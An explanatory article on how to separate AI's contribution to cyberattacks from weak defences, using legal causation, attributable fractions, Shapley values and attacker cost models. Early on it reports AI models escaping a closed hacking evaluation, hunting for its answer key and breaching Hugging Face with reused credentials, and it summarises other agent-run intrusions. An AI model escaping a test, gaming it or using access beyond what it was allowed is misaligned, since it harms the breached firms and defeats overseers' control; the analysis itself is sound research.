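# How Much Does AI Add to Cyberattacks? Separating AI Uplift from Weak Defences

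## What it means to ask how much AI added to a breach

In computer security, AI uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would with the next best tools. Governments, insurers and AI companies try to estimate it because it affects where effort should go. If uplift is large, restricting the help attackers can get from AI models matters a great deal. If it is small, it may be better to focus on reducing baseline insecurity, meaning the weaknesses in a target that an attacker could exploit without AI, such as stolen passwords that still work, excessive permissions and unpatched software. Uplift is hard to estimate because a breach needs both a capable attacker and a victim with something to exploit, and public accounts often establish little more than that AI was used.

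### One breach with two true explanations

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems and stolen credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program log in. The company attributed the entire intrusion to an autonomous agent system, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An AI agent is an AI model that runs tools and chooses its next steps with little human direction. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped from a closed test of their hacking abilities and searched for the test's answer key.

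GitGuardian, a security company, thought this was the first publicly documented case of an autonomous agent breaching a production company. It also noted that the rest of the incident was ordinary. The agent took credentials from one compromised system and reused them to get into production, as many human intruders have done for the past decade.

The AI agent and the reusable credential both caused the breach. The intrusion would not have happened without the agent, since nobody has reported a human who set out to commit one. Without credentials that worked in a second place, the agent would have stalled at that step, though it might have found another way around. When a breach needs two things, removing either one prevents it, so the shares analysts assign to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

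The definition of uplift is hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident because the attacker was the AI, so there is no "same attacker" to imagine with other tools. The comparison makes sense for most reported incidents, in which a person picks the target and AI does part of the work, but an analyst first has to know which part AI did.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a sequence of steps, and AI may matter a lot at one and hardly at all at the next. Analysts usually describe the steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, but six stages are enough for most purposes.

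| Stage | What the attacker does | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Chooses and studies targets, gathers or builds tools | Summarises public information, writes or reworks malicious code, searches software for flaws |
| Initial access | Gains the first foothold, through a flaw, a stolen login or a deceived employee | Writes fluent messages in the victim's language, adapts a known attack to a new target |
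| Securing the foothold | Keeps the access, gains higher privileges, avoids detection | Interprets errors, alters code that security software would recognise |
| Discovery | Maps the network and looks for credentials and data | Reads large numbers of files and settings quickly |
| Lateral movement | Spreads from the first machine to others in the network | Works out which systems a stolen credential opens |
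| Theft or damage | Copies data out, encrypts it, demands payment | Picks out the valuable records, drafts the demand |

A chatbot can help with any of these if a person uses its output on the target and reports the results back. An agent can act, read the result and act again without a person in between, which matters most after initial access, when each move depends on what the last one found. Alger (2026) reported such a case in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*. The attacker exploited a vulnerable programming notebook, collected credentials for Amazon's cloud from it, and used them to explore the victim's cloud account. The attack took less than an hour. Researchers at the security company Sysdig concluded that an agent had done the work that followed the break-in.

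That is still not the typical use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that 69% of 832 accounts banned from Anthropic's Claude for cyber misuse had used it to develop tools, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement.

Dividing an attack into stages also shows where a defence worked. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes an intrusion investigated by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers left moment-to-moment decisions to AI agents, which sped up every part of the attack. But when the attackers tried to plant a back door in the files that define the company's cloud systems, a routine rule against unapproved changes to those files stopped them. They still used stolen cloud credentials to run work on the victim's own AI services. Describing the incident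 only as "AI breached the company" leaves out which step failed and why.

### Three questions called attribution

Security people use "attribution" for at least three questions. The oldest is who carried out the attack, such as a criminal group, a government or an employee. Incident responders also ask which weakness let the attacker in. Since about 2023, people have also asked what AI contributed, which is called uplift.

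One answer can change without changing the others. For five days nobody outside OpenAI could have named the Hugging Face attacker, and when OpenAI did, the account of the weakness did not change. GitGuardian argued that without the attacker's identity, the incident report could have come from almost any breach of the past ten years. Naming the attacker also did not settle how much AI contributed. Knowing that a model ran the attack tells us that AI was sufficient for it, but not whether a competent human with ordinary tools would have got just as far.

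Headlines tend to confuse whether AI was used in a breach with how much it added. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported a breach that *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) described as the country's first AI-powered data breach. "AI-powered" indicates that an agent took part, but not whether the data would have been safe from the same attacker without one.

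The standard records do not help much. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the largest public collection of breach statistics, codes each case in a shared vocabulary with separate fields for the actor and the action. The seven action categories are malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental, none of which is AI. Logging in with a stolen password gets the same action code whether a person or an AI agent does it. To study attackers' use of AI, Verizon had to use a different source, Anthropic's records of banned accounts.

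### Do most breaches exploit easy weaknesses?

People who play down AI uplift usually start from the premise that most breaches exploit easy weaknesses anyway. Verizon's figures are an obvious way to test that premise. Nearly a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and incident response firms. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, meaning that data was confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party, and the victims were in 145 countries.

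Verizon looked at how attackers first got in across 20,023 breaches, leaving out accidents and misuse by insiders. Attackers exploited a software vulnerability in 31%, used phishing in 16% and abused credentials in 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, a live deception such as a phone call to a help desk. Verizon shows only selected routes, so the figures do not add up to 100%. The 13% for credentials counts only their use as the first step. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other route measured the same way.

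Phishing and stolen logins fit the premise well enough, as attackers used both for decades without AI. The 31% is a doubtful fit, because Verizon counted exploited flaws, and some of those were zero-days, meaning no patch existed when the attack came. Patrick Münch, chief security officer of the vulnerability management company Mondoo, restated the figure in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* (2026) as the share of breaches that start with an *unpatched* vulnerability. If that wording is taken to mean that the victims neglected to patch, it claims more than Verizon's figure supports.

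The available evidence on how many had a patch counts flaws rather than breaches, and it is mixed. Verizon examined the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and found 991 entries with attack activity over the previous 12 months. Nearly half were under persistent attack, with activity visible on 96% of days on average. Of those, 80% had entered the public register of flaws before 2024, which gave organisations roughly two years to patch. This appears to strongly support the premise.

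By contrast, Verizon's review of the year reports that 29% of known exploited vulnerabilities were attacked before public disclosure. The figure almost certainly comes from the security company VulnCheck. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, and found evidence of exploitation for 28.96% of them *on or before* the day the flaw's entry appeared in the public register. "Before disclosure" is therefore too strong. Garrity notes that same-day cases are not all zero-days, and he told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the registration date simplifies a more complex reality. VulnCheck also published the register entries for 81 of the 884 flaws itself. A flaw that is registered because attacks on it have come to light will automatically count as attacked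 before publication.

VulnCheck also compiles its own list, which is much longer than CISA's, which grew by 245 entries that year. VulnCheck's list includes only flaws with no earlier sign of exploitation, so it leaves out the old ones that Verizon found under constant attack.

Neither count converts into a share of breaches. Suppose, for illustration, that 29% of the breaches in Verizon's 31% involved a flaw nobody could yet have patched. That would be about 9% of all the breaches examined, and the other 22% would involve flaws that defenders knew about. The real split could be quite different, because one flaw can have one victim or thousands. In 2025, for example, attackers used a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software around the world weeks before its disclosure, and that whole campaign is a single entry in a count of flaws.

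The premise therefore holds in a modified form. Most entry routes in the data were open to attackers without AI, and many were open because of lapses in routine defences such as patching, strong authentication and limited privileges. Patching could not have stopped some of the 31%, though the share is unknown. A zero-day can still count as baseline insecurity if a human could have found and used it without AI, but it would be odd to call it an easy weakness or to blame the victim.

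The sample's age is one limit on what it can show about AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the "explosion" in attackers' use of AI to research vulnerabilities, and blames slow patching. The data are useful for understanding how attackers got in before that, but they are a poor guide to late 2026.

The other is selection. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, explains that a case enters the data only if the attack succeeded and someone noticed and reported it. Every victim in the sample had defences that failed, so weaknesses are to be expected there. They are also common elsewhere. In a separate dataset, 37% of organisations had a cloud administrator account with multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) switched off. A weakness that widespread cannot by itself explain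 why one organisation suffered a breach and another did not.

### The attacker's next best tool

The size of AI's uplift depends on what attackers could have done without it. Real attackers already have search engines, published attack code, ready-made malware and people they can pay, so comparing AI with having nothing makes it look far more powerful than it is. Help Net Security describes brokers who package and sell stolen credentials, and ransomware groups that buy their way in and save their effort for the later stages. If such a group uses an AI model to find a way in instead, the uplift is whatever the group gained in money, time or reach by not having to buy access.

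In an invented example, a novice with no tools would get into 1 of 100 target companies. With search engines and a rented phishing kit, the same novice would get into 9, and with AI as well, 12. AI appears to add 11 companies when compared with having no tools, but it adds only 3 when compared with having the search engines and phishing kit. The second figure measures what would change if the novice lost access to AI, because they would still have the other tools.

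The baseline also differs between attackers, so a single average cannot describe what AI adds for both a government agency and a teenager with no money. The agency can assign a team to a target, so AI may save it labour without making any new attack possible. The teenager cannot hire anyone, so a free model may be the closest available substitute for a colleague.

When the question is about one particular model, the attacker's next best tool may be another model. The uplift from a single model can therefore be close to zero even when the uplift from AI as a whole is large, so it helps to check which of the two a claim is about. Hugging Face, as a defender, had to switch models when it began to analyse the attack. The leading models it tried refused some of the work because their safeguards blocked tasks involving malware, so it used GLM, a Chinese model family, instead. An attacker refused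 by one company's models can also switch to another's.

### One incident, one campaign, one year

For a single incident, the question is whether the breach would have happened, or gone as far, if the attacker had lacked AI. Investigators can learn what an AI agent did from logs and recovered tools, but they must infer what the attacker would have done without it from the attacker's known skills and the difficulty of each step. Unit 42 made this kind of judgement when it summed up its case as "AI-assisted operational efficiency". In its view, AI made the attack faster but brought no breakthrough in method.

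AI can be unnecessary for each breach in a campaign and still increase the number of breaches. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, reported on a single operator who used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. Suppose the operator could have broken into any one of the 27 by hand in a week, but had only nine weeks to spare (both durations are invented). AI would not have been necessary for any particular victim, but without it the operator would have reached nine organisations instead of 27. An investigator who examined the victims one at a time could conclude that AI was unnecessary in every case, and miss that it accounted for two-thirds of the breaches.

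Unlike estimates at the two smaller scales, an estimate for a whole year has to account for criminals competing for the same exposed systems. If one criminal uses an AI agent to breach a company that another would have breached the following month, AI has changed the culprit and the date but not the annual total. Defenders use AI too, and Hugging Face credited it with helping to detect the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. Anyone estimating what AI added to a year's breaches therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with a year in which only attackers lack AI or one in which defenders lack it too.

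## How to divide cause between AI and weak defences

The usual way to decide whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American law. For a breach, an analyst has to apply the test twice, asking first whether the attacker would have got in with the next best tools instead of AI, and then whether the attacker would have got in with AI if the firm had closed the weakness. A factor is a cause if the answer to its question is no, and in many breaches both answers are no.

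Neither answer is easy to establish. The encyclopedia gives the example of a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tugboat, after which a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Nobody can be sure that a crewmate would have thrown the preserver in time, or far enough. The question is also vague until someone specifies what would have happened instead of the defendant's act, because heavy seas might have destroyed the preserver anyway. The definition of AI uplift settles this for AI by assuming that an attacker without it would use the next best tools. The analyst still has to specify what would replace the weakness. A firm that had not reused a password might have had strong authentication, or another weak password.

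### Where the but-for test fails

The best-known problem with the but-for test is overdetermination, where more than one thing was enough to cause the harm. In the standard legal example, two fires join and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so removing one would not have saved the house. The test therefore implies that neither fire caused the loss, a conclusion courts reject.

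Suppose two criminals copy the same customer database on the same night. One uses an AI agent and an unpatched server, and the other works by hand with a stolen login. The data would still have leaked if only the agent or only the login had been missing. Weaknesses can overlap in the same way. If one attacker could have used either the server or the login, fixing only one of them would not have prevented the theft. A firm with enough weaknesses could therefore use the but-for test to excuse each one.

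*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, has this problem too. An investigator replays a recorded incident with one agent removed and lets the others react. If the others can do the missing agent's work, each agent's measured effect is close to zero. To get around this, *HANSARD* proposes removing several agents together or holding some recorded events fixed while removing one. Both methods also work for weaknesses in defences. For example, an analyst can ask what would have happened if the firm had both patched the server and blocked the login.

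Some legal theorists replace the but-for test with a looser one, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The AI agent and the unpatched server were together enough to leak the database, and the server alone was not, so the agent counts as a cause. This matches most people's intuition about the two fires. But the test doesn't help measure uplift, which is the difference AI made to the outcome, because here the outcome would have been the same without AI.

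A company breached with the help of AI might otherwise have been breached a little later by a second attacker without it. An analyst counting a year's breaches should treat this one as happening anyway, but the law would hold the first attacker responsible, because courts ask whether the harm would have happened *when* it did. Both answers are right if the analyst says which event each one is about. Describing the event in ever finer detail doesn't help because, as the encyclopedia notes, with enough detail everything becomes a cause of everything else. A break-in that took 40 minutes instead of 41 would count as a different breach, even though it is essentially the same one.

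AI may also just make a breach happen sooner, in March instead of November. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, Höfler (2005) separates people who would never have developed a disease without an exposure from people who would have developed it later. Courts count both as caused by the exposure. Standard statistics largely miss the second kind, as an example in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows. Two people are exposed to a hazard, and each has an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies early, their twin dies later but before the study ends, and the other pair survives. The exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group, but each group has one death by the end of the study, so comparing the death counts shows no effect.

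An annual count of breaches also misses changes in timing, which can matter. If AI causes 50 breaches to happen in March instead of November, the firms lose eight months in which they might have patched. Without AI, some of those breaches might never have happened. An analyst who assumes that a delayed attack always succeeds eventually will underestimate what AI added.

Everyday judgments of cause do not follow the but-for test closely. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system chooses to do it by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 and the user's at 42.2. In another version the user ordered the hacking, and the ratings reversed, with 62.2 for the AI and 82 for the user.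 Yet in that second version, participants' estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the AI did not differ significantly from their estimates without the user. Their causal ratings seem to have depended on who chose the method. If that holds outside the experiment, people will blame AI for more breaches as agents become more autonomous, even if uplift stays the same.

### From one breach to many

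With many breaches, the but-for question becomes a count. Let N1 be the number of breaches that happened and N0 the number that would have happened without some cause. The attributable fraction is the share of observed breaches that would not have happened without that cause:

(N1 − N0) / N1

If 500 firms suffered breaches and 400 would have suffered them without AI, the attributable fraction for AI is 20%. Analysts can observe at least some of the actual breaches, but they have to estimate how many would have happened without AI. Most disagreements about AI uplift are about that estimate.

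For a single breach, the counterpart of the attributable fraction is the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines it as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a given cause, given that both occurred. It applies only to breaches in which the attacker used AI, whereas the attributable fraction covers all breaches. Suppose attackers used AI in 400 of 1,000 breaches and the probability of necessity averages 50% across those 400. AI was then necessary for about 200 breaches, so the attributable fraction for all 1,000 is 20%.

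Nobody can observe the same breach with and without AI, so the probability of necessity has to come from comparing groups. The comparison uses the risk ratio, which is the chance of a breach with the cause divided by the chance without it. Tian and Pearl prove that, under two conditions,

probability of necessity = 1 − 1/(risk ratio)

In an invented example, attackers with AI breach 30 of the 1,000 firms they target, and attackers without AI breach 10 of 1,000 similar firms, so the risk ratio is 3. About 10 of the 30 breaches would have happened anyway, which leaves 20 that needed AI. The probability that any one of the 30 needed AI is therefore 20/30, or 1 − 1/3. A risk ratio of 2 gives a probability of one half, and courts have often used a ratio above 2 as the threshold for "more probable than not".

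### The two conditions

The first condition is no confounding, which means that attackers who use AI and those who don't must not differ in anything else that affects success. Real attackers are unlikely to meet this condition. If skilled gangs adopt AI first, they might succeed in 30% of attacks while everyone else succeeds in 10%, and the formula would give a probability of necessity of 67%. But if those gangs would have succeeded in 24% of attacks without AI, the true figure is only 20%, and the rest of the gap is due to skill. The formula can also underestimate AI's contribution. If novices are the keenest users of AI, and it raises their success rate from 2% to the 10% that other attackers achieve without it, the risk ratio is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the true figure for the novices is 80%.

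Randomly assigning AI to some attackers removes confounding, but even a perfect experiment may not answer a question about attackers who *chose* to use AI. Tian and Pearl give the example of a made-up lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the formula gives a probability of necessity of only 12.5%. When patients choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

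Combining the two sets of figures changes the answer to 100%. The experiment implies that 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Outside the experiment, half the patients don't take it, and deaths among them come to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. That accounts for everyone who would have died without the drug, so every user who died must have died because of it. Similarly, AI could be essential to the particular criminals who rely on it even if a trial finds little average benefit.

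The second condition is that the cause never prevents the outcome. For AI, this means no attacker fails to breach a target with AI that they would have breached without it. That could easily be false, because an AI agent may make so many rapid requests that it sets off an alarm a patient human would have avoided, or the company that runs the model may notice the attack and warn the victim.

Suppose attackers would breach 20 of 100 firms without AI and 30 with it. The formula attributes 10 of the 30 breaches to AI, or 33%. If AI also made the attackers fail at 5 of the original 20 firms, only 15 of the 30 breaches would have happened anyway, and the correct share is 50%. Tian and Pearl show that when a cause can also prevent the outcome and there is no confounding, the formula gives the minimum share. In this example, any share from 33% to 100% is consistent with the success rates.

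### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Without AI, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on firms with weak defences and 1,000 on hardened firms. They succeed in 20% of attempts on the weak firms and 1% of attempts on the hardened ones, which gives 200 + 10 = 210 breaches. With AI, they make five times as many attempts on both kinds of firm and succeed at the same rates, which gives 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 breaches.

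To divide the cause between AI and weak defences, the analyst also needs to know how many breaches would occur if every firm were hardened. If 1% of attempts on hardened firms succeeded, the 10,000 attempts made with AI would produce 100 breaches, and the 2,000 made without it would produce 20.

| | Half the attempts hit weak firms | Every firm hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 210 | 20 |
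| Attackers with AI | 1,050 | 100 |

Removing AI cuts breaches from 1,050 to 210, preventing 840, or 80%. Hardening every firm cuts them from 1,050 to 100, preventing 950, or about 90%. The two attributable fractions add up to about 170%.

There is no mistake in the arithmetic. The 1,050 breaches fall into four groups:

- 20 would have happened with neither AI nor weak defences.
- 80 needed AI but not weak defences.
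- 190 needed weak defences but not AI.
- 760 needed both.

Removing AI prevents the 80 breaches and the 760, and hardening defences prevents the 190 and the 760, so adding the two shares counts the 760 twice. Those 760 breaches are the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both causes are present. An analyst can calculate it from the table as 1,050 − 210 − 100 + 20.

When epidemiologists calculate the share of disease attributable to each risk factor separately, the shares often add up to more than 100%, as Levine explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2006). According to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the shares for ischaemic heart disease would total almost 270%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* separates the overlaps among five risk factors for oesophageal cancer deaths, whose shares total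 115.8%. The factors acting alone account for a combined 41.9% of deaths and their interactions for about 33%, which leaves roughly a quarter for everything else.

A headline that AI "caused 80%" of breaches and another that weak defences caused 90% can therefore both be true, because the two percentages don't have to add up to 100.

Whether AI and weak defences appear to interact depends on whether an analyst compares ratios or differences. AI multiplies breaches by five at both weak and hardened firms, so an analyst who compared ratios would find the same effect everywhere. But AI adds 800 breaches at the weak firms and 40 at the hardened ones. Höfler argues for comparing differences here, because only a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects shows that the two causes must have acted together in at least some cases.

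The choice of what to count matters even more. AI caused no *efficacy uplift*, which is a rise in the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. That chance stayed at 20% at weak firms and 1% at hardened ones, so a researcher who compared success rates would conclude that there was no uplift at all. The whole increase in breaches was *volume uplift*, which is a rise in the number of attacks attempted. The formula gives the right answer when applied to firms instead of attempts. If there are 20,000 firms and none is breached more than once, a firm's risk over the year rises from 1.05% to 5.25%. The risk ratio is 5, so the formula gives 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

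The 90% for weak defences also depends on what counts as hardened. If the comparison were with firms that nobody could breach, the share would be 100%, since every breach exploits some weakness. Levine similarly points out that counting every woman over 15 as exposed to a risk factor for breast cancer would yield an attributable fraction of 100% and explain nothing. The claim that weak defences cause nearly all breaches is informative only if it specifies defences that a firm could realistically have had.

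### Splitting the overlap

People sometimes want shares that add up to the total, as an insurer might when dividing a year's losses into categories. One approach is to remove the causes one after the other and credit each with the drop in breaches, but the shares then depend on the order. In the example, the two causes together account for 1,030 breaches, the total of 1,050 minus the 20 expected with neither. Removing AI first credits it with 840 and leaves 190 for weak defences. Hardening the firms first credits weak defences with 950 and leaves 80 for AI.

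The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each cause's share over all the possible orders. AI gets the average of 840 and 80, which is 460. Weak defences get the average of 950 and 190, which is 570. With two causes, this is the same as splitting the 760 shared breaches equally and adding 380 to the number each cause produced alone.

*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses the method to divide the error in a forecast of loan losses among three models that feed into it. The paper lists the method's attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, a factor that changes nothing gets nothing, and factors that contribute equally get equal shares. The method is also linear, so an analyst can calculate shares for each industry separately and add them up. These properties make a Shapley split a good format for recording each factor's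 share and for comparing one year's breaches with another's without arguing about the order in which to add the factors.

Calculating exact Shapley values, however, requires the outcome for every combination of causes. *AutoCF* (2026), a system for simulating floods, can do this for three drivers of a flood because it simulates all eight combinations. AI and weak defences have only four combinations, but an analyst can observe the outcome of just one, the 1,050 breaches that happened, and must estimate the other three.

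The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose each of the 760 shared breaches needed two separate weaknesses, an unpatched server and an account with too many permissions. Listing these as two causes instead of one reduces AI's part of the overlap from a half to a third, or from 380 breaches to about 253, even though the attacks are the same. This is a reason to publish the four groups alongside the split. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction between decomposition, which identifies every interaction, and attribution, which reduces the result to one number per factor.

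The Shapley split is a poor guide to spending. In the example, the Shapley values are 460 breaches for AI and 570 for weak defences, but removing AI completely would prevent 840 breaches and hardening every firm would prevent 950. More importantly, nobody can buy either option. Suppose that restrictions on AI models would stop a tenth of the extra attempts for $1 million, and that a security programme would harden a fifth of the weak firms for $10 million. The restrictions would prevent 84 breaches, or 84 per million dollars, and the programme would prevent 190, or 19 per million dollars. The restrictions are the better buy even though AI has the smaller Shapley value. At other costs, the programme would be the better buy, but the Shapley values would be the same.

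Levine goes further and argues that an attributable fraction has no meaning as a measure of preventable disease unless someone can name an intervention that would bring about the reduction and change nothing else. Ending obesity through diet would affect mortality differently from ending it through liposuction. "Removing AI" could likewise mean putting safeguards on the leading models or banning the release of model weights, and attackers could get around these to different degrees. Levine also cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's view that it is meaningless to divide up causes that act together. That seems too strong for a split used only as an accounting convention, but it is a fair objection to reading 460 as the number of breaches that AI really caused.

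### The comparison with extreme weather

Climate scientists have the same difficulty in deciding whether climate change caused a particular heatwave, because heatwaves happened before industrial emissions and each has several causes. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers compare how likely and intense the event is in the current climate with how likely and intense it would be without human emissions. Much of the evidence comes from running climate models under both sets of conditions. If the event has probability p1 with emissions and p0 without them, the "fraction of attributable risk" is 1 − p0/p1.

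*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) points out that this is the probability of necessity under the same two conditions. The paper reworks an earlier study of the 2003 European heatwave, using round values from within that study's estimates: one such summer every 125 years with emissions and every 1,250 years without. The probability of necessity is 0.9, so emissions were very likely necessary for the heatwave. The probability of *sufficiency*, the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event in a case where neither was present, is about 0.007, so emissions were almost certainly not enough to cause the heatwave in that year.

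Hannart and colleagues argue that a cause doesn't have to be both necessary and sufficient, as people assume when they say that a single event with many causes can't be attributed to any one of them. In the invented breaches, AI was often necessary but rarely sufficient. For a firm that suffered a breach, the probability that AI was necessary is 80%. For a firm that would have escaped without AI in circulation, the chance that AI leads to a breach is only about 4%. An investigator looking back at an incident mainly needs the first number, while someone forecasting the harm from a new model also needs the second.

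The division of cause also depends on the length of the period. When Hannart and colleagues considered the chance of at least one such heatwave in 200 years, necessity fell to about 0.8 and sufficiency rose to about 0.8, on the simplifying assumption that the odds stayed constant from year to year. A firm with weak defences will probably suffer a breach eventually, with or without AI. So AI may well have been necessary for a breach this March, but it is much less likely to have been necessary for the firm to have had any breach in the past decade.

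The disagreement over success rates and totals resembles a dispute about the 2010 Russian heatwave. One group of researchers called the heatwave "mainly natural in origin", while another estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without recent warming. Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) found in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that the two groups were answering different questions. Natural variation explained most of the heatwave's *magnitude*, while outside influence explained most of the change in its *probability*. Likewise, "AI attacks work no better than ordinary ones" and "AI caused most of this year's breaches" are both true in the worked example.

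Even in climate science, confidence in attribution depends on the type of event. The National Academies report the most confidence for extreme heat and cold, and the least for events such as tornadoes, where records are limited and global models miss the small-scale processes. Breaches are more like tornadoes, because many go unreported and no one has a well-tested model of what cybercrime would look like without AI.

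The larger difference is that attackers adapt. In a climate simulation the researcher sets the level of emissions, which rules out confounding by design, whereas criminals decide for themselves whether to use AI. A heatwave also does not change course because a city has installed air conditioning, but the attacker in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) can observe the defender's security controls before deciding whether to attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) accounts for adaptation by treating each "parameter of nature" in its model as an attacker's choice. Tian and Pearl had warned more generally that their probabilities are a valid guide to policy only if the system stays constant in the meantime, which they thought more plausible for patients than for economies.

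The worked example assumed that attackers would keep choosing targets in the same way. If they lost AI and aimed all their remaining 2,000 attempts at weak firms, there would be 400 breaches instead of 210, and removing AI would prevent 62% of breaches instead of 80%. Hardening could also prevent fewer breaches than the example suggests. If half of the weak firms improved their defences and attackers moved those attempts to the other half, the improved firms would be safer, but the total would still be 1,050 breaches.

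## Economic models of the attacker

The worked example above assumed that AI multiplied the number of attacks by five. Economic models are meant to explain where such a number would come from. They treat the attacker as someone deciding whether an attack is worth the money, and AI and weak defences affect different parts of that decision.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, set out the basic rule. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, V what the attacker gains if it does, and C what the attack costs. The expected profit is pV − C, so an attacker who is in it for the money goes ahead only if

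pV > C

Dividing both sides by p gives V > C/p. Here C/p is the average cost of one successful attack, so a victim is worth attacking only if its value, V, exceeds that cost.

Weak defences raise p, the probability that an attack succeeds. AI mainly lowers C, the attacker's cost, because it does work that attackers would otherwise do themselves or pay for. But AI could also raise p. Guo and colleagues model p as depending on what attackers and defenders spend, and they expect AI to give attackers more success per dollar, which could come from better attempts as well as cheaper ones.

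### The smallest victim worth attacking

In an invented example, an attack costs $5,000 and succeeds against a weakly defended firm 20% of the time, so the attacker breaks even only if a successful attack brings in $25,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the break-even amount drops to $2,500. If firms then harden their systems until only 2% of attacks succeed, it rises back to $25,000.

| Smallest worthwhile victim | Weak defences (p = 0.2) | Hardened defences (p = 0.02) |
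|---|---|---|
| Without AI (C = $5,000) | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| With AI (C = $500) | $2,500 | $25,000 |

The number of weakly defended firms AI adds to the list depends on how many are worth between $2,500 and $25,000 to an attacker. Suppose 1,000 firms are worth more than $25,000. If all the others are worth less than $1,000, AI adds none. If another 60,000 are worth about $10,000 each, it adds all 60,000. In a less extreme case, the number of firms above a given value grows tenfold each time that value falls to a tenth. Then 10,000 firms are worth more than $2,500, and AI adds 9,000.

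With that distribution, AI and weak defences together put 10,000 firms on the list. Removing AI alone would take 9,000 of them off, and so would hardening defences alone. With neither AI nor weak defences, 100 firms would remain, so 8,100 are on the list only because both factors are present. This is the same kind of interaction as before, but here it follows from the attacker's calculation.

Hardening also reduces breaches below their pre-AI level, as well as restoring the old list of targets. Before AI, attackers who tried each of the 1,000 most valuable firms once would have breached 200 of them. With AI and hardened defences, they would try the same 1,000 and breach 20. Some of that advantage disappears if attackers use the savings to try again. If ten attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance, at least one succeeds about 18% of the time, and together they cost the same $5,000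 as one attempt did before. But attempts on the same firm are rarely independent, because whatever blocked the first will often block later ones.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) states the rule from the defender's side. Attacks stop being profitable once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − C/V, where C is the cost of an attack and V is the victim's value to the attacker. For a victim worth $25,000, that threshold is 80% when an attack costs $5,000 and 98% when it costs $500, so making very cheap attacks unprofitable requires blocking almost all of them.

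The other option is to reduce what a successful intruder can earn. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can invest only in discovery with one who can also pay for a faster response. When attacks are cheapest, the second defender puts all the extra money into response. The expected time under compromise falls from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's total cost falls from 6.57 to 4.10. The figures depend on the parameters chosen, but the direction makes sense because an intruder with less time can usually steal less.

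Guo and colleagues also predict that a firm will give up on defence unless its expected loss, including the cost of the defence, is smaller than V. This assumes that an undefended firm is certain to lose everything. But most undefended targets lose nothing in a given year, and a good model of attackers has to explain why.

### Why attackers leave most vulnerable targets alone

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that an attack that works on one victim can lose money when tried on everyone. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

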